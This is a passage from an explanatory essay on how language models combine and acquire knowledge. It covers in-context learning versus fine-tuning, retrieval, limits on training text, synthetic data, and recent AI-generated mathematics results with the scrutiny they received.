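Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a collection of facts with putting the same facts in its context. When they repeated the test with invented celebrities, the model reversed the facts (inferring "B is A" from "A is B") almost perfectly in context but almost never after fine-tuning.

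The experiments also used made-up words so that the model couldn't rely on knowledge from pretraining. For example, from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should infer that all troff are yomp. The model was much better at such inferences when the statements were in its context than when it had been fine-tuned on them. It was also better at reversing made-up comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", when they were in its context, though the difference was smaller.

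A larger test used 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships but invented names. Fine-tuned models could reverse some of these relationships, probably because other facts supported the reversals. For example, a model that learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings has another way to connect eagles with birds. Putting the facts in context still worked better overall, but it barely helped when the collection contained only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

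Lampinen and colleagues then had a model reason about the facts in context and added its inferences to the fine-tuning text. With this addition, fine-tuning matched putting the facts in context on the celebrity test and beat it on many of the other tests. Developers can therefore have the model do the reasoning once, during training, instead of giving it the whole text for every question.

*Connecting the Dots* found the opposite. With examples in its context, GPT-3.5 did worse than after fine-tuning and essentially failed to identify the cities. Its context could fit at most 200 examples, although going from 10 to 200 had hardly helped. The researchers also didn't let it write out its reasoning. Together, the results suggest that context works better for a few explicit statements, while training can work better for many weak clues. A newer model with a long context and written reasoning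 might do well at both.

### Which failures remain in 2026?

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models are better at combining familiar facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026). One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so the answer is radon). GPT-4 answered about 10% of such two-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered only about a third of three-step questions correctly.

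Leading models now usually reason in writing before they answer a hard question. This largely removes the failures on even months, comparisons and two-step questions, because each becomes a series of simple recalls.

Written reasoning helps less with reversed facts. If a model can't get from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son, Tom Cruise, there may be no intermediate fact to write down. It can list likely actors and recall each one's mother, but this works only if the right person is on the list. GPT-4 could find the verse before a given Bible verse by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number, but most facts aren't numbered.

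Calderon and colleagues found that recent models failed to recall facts especially often when the facts were rarely mentioned or the question was reversed. The models could recall many of the missed facts by working step by step, so the reversal curse has weakened in practice but not disappeared.

The question in each of these tests also indicates which facts to combine. To answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?", for example, the model has to recall who Russ married and then where that person was born. A scientist who connects two papers usually has to notice the connection without such a question, and these experiments don't test whether models can do that.

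### What a searchable library adds

These results show that retrieval has an advantage besides extra storage. Retrieval puts a document's facts in the model's context, where the model can reverse, compare and combine them more easily than facts it has learned only through fine-tuning. Searching by words also works regardless of the order in which a sentence states a fact, so a search for "A Journey Through Time" finds the sentence about Daphne Barrington whether the title or her name comes first.

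The search still has to find all the necessary facts without too many irrelevant ones. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that models tend to do no better than random guessing on two-step questions when their input also contains distracting statements. A tiny transformer they trained on such problems guessed for a long time, then quickly learned to ignore the distractions and reached 100% accuracy. So a model has to learn to use a document selectively.

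Even when the search works, accuracy depends on the model that reads the results. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the search program found a passage from the right article for 99.6% of the questions, but Llama 3 8B answered only 60.4% correctly. GPT-4 answered 86.1% correctly when it had the whole article. GPT-4 had an advantage, since a few passages may leave out something important, but missing text is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

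Searching a library helps least when the answer is spread across many documents. A search for City 50337, which stands for Paris, would return a few of its distances from other places, but none of those pages would mention Paris. A model that knows geography and can reason in writing might identify the city from three distances, but it would need the results of more than a hundred flips to tell the two coins apart.

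## What happens when a system has read all the text there is?

A model that could combine everything it had read would still be limited by what people have written. Developers have improved models partly by training them on more text, but the supply of text is finite.

### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text people have written and when training would use all of it. They started with Google's index, which they thought covered about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly

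$$\frac{250\text{ billion}\times 7{,}000}{4}\approx 440\text{ trillion tokens}$$

All three inputs are uncertain, so Villalobos and colleagues used a range for each. This gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues then reduced their estimate to 10–40% of the text, because models learn better when developers discard low-quality pages. They multiplied the remainder by three to five, because developers can train on the same text several times. The result is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, of which only 60 to 100 trillion would be unique.

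In 2024 the largest training sets had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 58 trillion in 2026 and 332 trillion in 2028. A second projection, based on how much computing power developers could afford, was similar until about 2030. Combining the two gave a median date of 2028 for running out of text, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The text would run out about a year sooner if developers trained models on far more text than is efficient for their size, as Meta did with LLaMA-3 8B. Developers usually do this because small models are cheaper to run.

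The first version of the study, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The date moved because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be at least as good for training as books and articles, and that models can learn from repeated text.

Outsiders can't tell how close developers are to the limit in 2026, because the leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets. Among the models Wang and colleagues compared, Qwen3.5 2B used the most text, at 36 trillion tokens. That is about an eighth of the 300 trillion, and other models may have written some of it.

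Running out of text might make little difference to a model's average loss. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the part of the loss due to limited training text was about 0.25 for GPT-3. It falls to 0.084 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.036 at 300 trillion, and even an infinite supply beyond that point could lower the loss by only that last amount. However, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller training runs. Average loss also hardly reflects rarely mentioned facts, which a model would be most likely to lack if text ran short.

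### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much a model gains from reading the same text again. If $U$ is the amount of different text and $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, their formula says that training on it is worth about as much as training once on

$$D=U\left[1+15.4\left(1-e^{-R/15.4}\right)\right]$$

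tokens of new text. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, which is nearly as good as having four times as much. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.6 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. Adding computer code to the training text gave roughly another doubling.

In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues reached the same loss with about a fifth as much text by combining several models and discouraging each from memorizing. They trained on only 200 million tokens, so the gain may be smaller at the scale of the leading models.

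Another approach is to train diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Each pass hides different tokens, so a page the model has already seen becomes a new exercise. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) attributes the interest in repetition to the web growing roughly linearly while the computing power for training grows exponentially. Such methods can help a model learn more of what a page contains, but they can't add facts the page leaves out.

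### Text that models write

Models could easily generate the amount of text needed. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

Rare knowledge can disappear when models train on text written by earlier models. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model writes 1,000 documents that become the only training text for its successor. Even if the model mentions the fact as often as people did, there is a 37% chance that none of the documents includes it. The successor then can't learn it, and neither can any later model. Common facts survive, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

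In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small models, each on text from the one before. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. The researchers called this decline model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that collapse didn't occur when they kept the original human text and added the models' text to it. Developers have good reason to keep the human text, so complete collapse is unlikely.

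A more basic limit is that a model can't supply facts it doesn't have, even when it rewrites documents with a method like EntiGraph.

Training on its own successful attempts can teach a model something that its text alone couldn't, if something outside the model can reject the mistakes. When a checking program passes only one attempt in 1,000, finding out which one passed provides about 10 bits of information. This works best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can do the checking.

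### Private text, pictures and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets grow so fast. Using private messages would also seriously violate people's privacy, and competing companies control different parts of the supply.

Developers could pay people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

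Villalobos and colleagues also converted the web's images and video into equivalent amounts of text. They got 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video, which they considered too little to prevent a shortage. Scientific instruments produce much more data, especially on DNA, but it isn't clear how much of it would help a language model with anything other than DNA.

### Learning from what happens

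In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued that AI systems were approaching the limit of what they could learn from human text. They said developers had already used most of the best text, and that text can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They wanted systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, because as a system improves, it can attempt harder tasks and generate better data.

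Silver and Sutton also wanted rewards to come from measurements of the world, such as a heart rate or an exam result. If a person scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the system learns to produce plans that the person likes and cannot discover a good plan that the person would reject.

One of Silver and Sutton's examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by practicing with a program that checked them. Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned something similar for Cyc's third stage, learning by discovery. But AlphaProof still needed people's proofs to get started, and Silver and Sutton had less evidence from subjects where answers take longer to check.

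### Problems that nobody had solved

If a model could do only what its training text had shown it, it couldn't solve a problem that nobody had solved before. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, but it can be hard to tell whether a solution is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he had missed.

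Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a better test. Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and seemed especially difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

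GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one of these in all six attempts and another in only one of three.

Requiring Lean makes the test harder. When another OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, the argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized.

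By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The models that Epoch AI had tested by then all had knowledge cutoffs of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the problems, so they couldn't have memorized the solutions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

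On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

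About 42% of the main results come with Lean proofs. A Lean proof guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release. For its own test, Epoch AI had taken or prepared the formal statements beforehand, so a model couldn't substitute an easier problem.

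One of the strongest claims is that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues consider this result comparatively safe because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and someone has repeated the Lean check. A claim about which equations have solutions in fractions is less secure because it depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

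OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated mathematics manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but said its involvement didn't validate the results (Mediafax, *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*).

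A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and published a Lean proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the solution was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, has called it "apparently" solved and still has to review the proof. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, this result is weaker evidence of what a model can discover alone.

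Even if only the formally checked results hold up, models can produce mathematics that wasn't in their training text, though they often build it from ideas that were. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The result is still new, since human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, but the combination suggests that the model needed the text to reach it.

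It's less clear who chose the questions. Some were so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had generated them itself. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model also identified on its own which questions were worth asking.

### When checking takes an experiment

A theorem follows from the axioms, so it adds no bits to them, just as the city of work adds none to Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Finding a proof may take a huge amount of computation, but it requires no new facts about the world. A shortage of text should therefore matter least in mathematics.

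Many important medical facts don't follow from anything people have written. Doctors learned that ACE inhibitors can cause a cough by observing patients who took them. A model might have predicted this from what was known about the body, but testing the prediction and measuring how often the cough occurred would still have required patients.

Experiments are also much slower than proof checkers. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is right. A program that checks one idea per second can test them all in less than three hours, while a laboratory that tests one a day needs 27 years. More laboratories would speed this up, but each costs money, and they can't shorten some experiments, such as a study of a drug's effects over five years. Measurements also contain errors, so an experiment with a promising result may have to be repeated before anyone can rely on it.

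Many subjects fall in between. A program can test software in seconds, although passing the tests doesn't prove the software does what its users want. Engineers can simulate a bridge because they know the relevant physics well, but nobody can simulate a whole patient accurately enough to replace a drug trial. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences, often without a new experiment, but it learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had determined experimentally over decades.

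Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments by ruling out bad ideas. If a model narrowed the 10,000 ideas to 100, the laboratory would need about three months rather than 27 years. The laboratory would still have to test those 100, just as Dendral needed an NMR spectrum as well as its rules.
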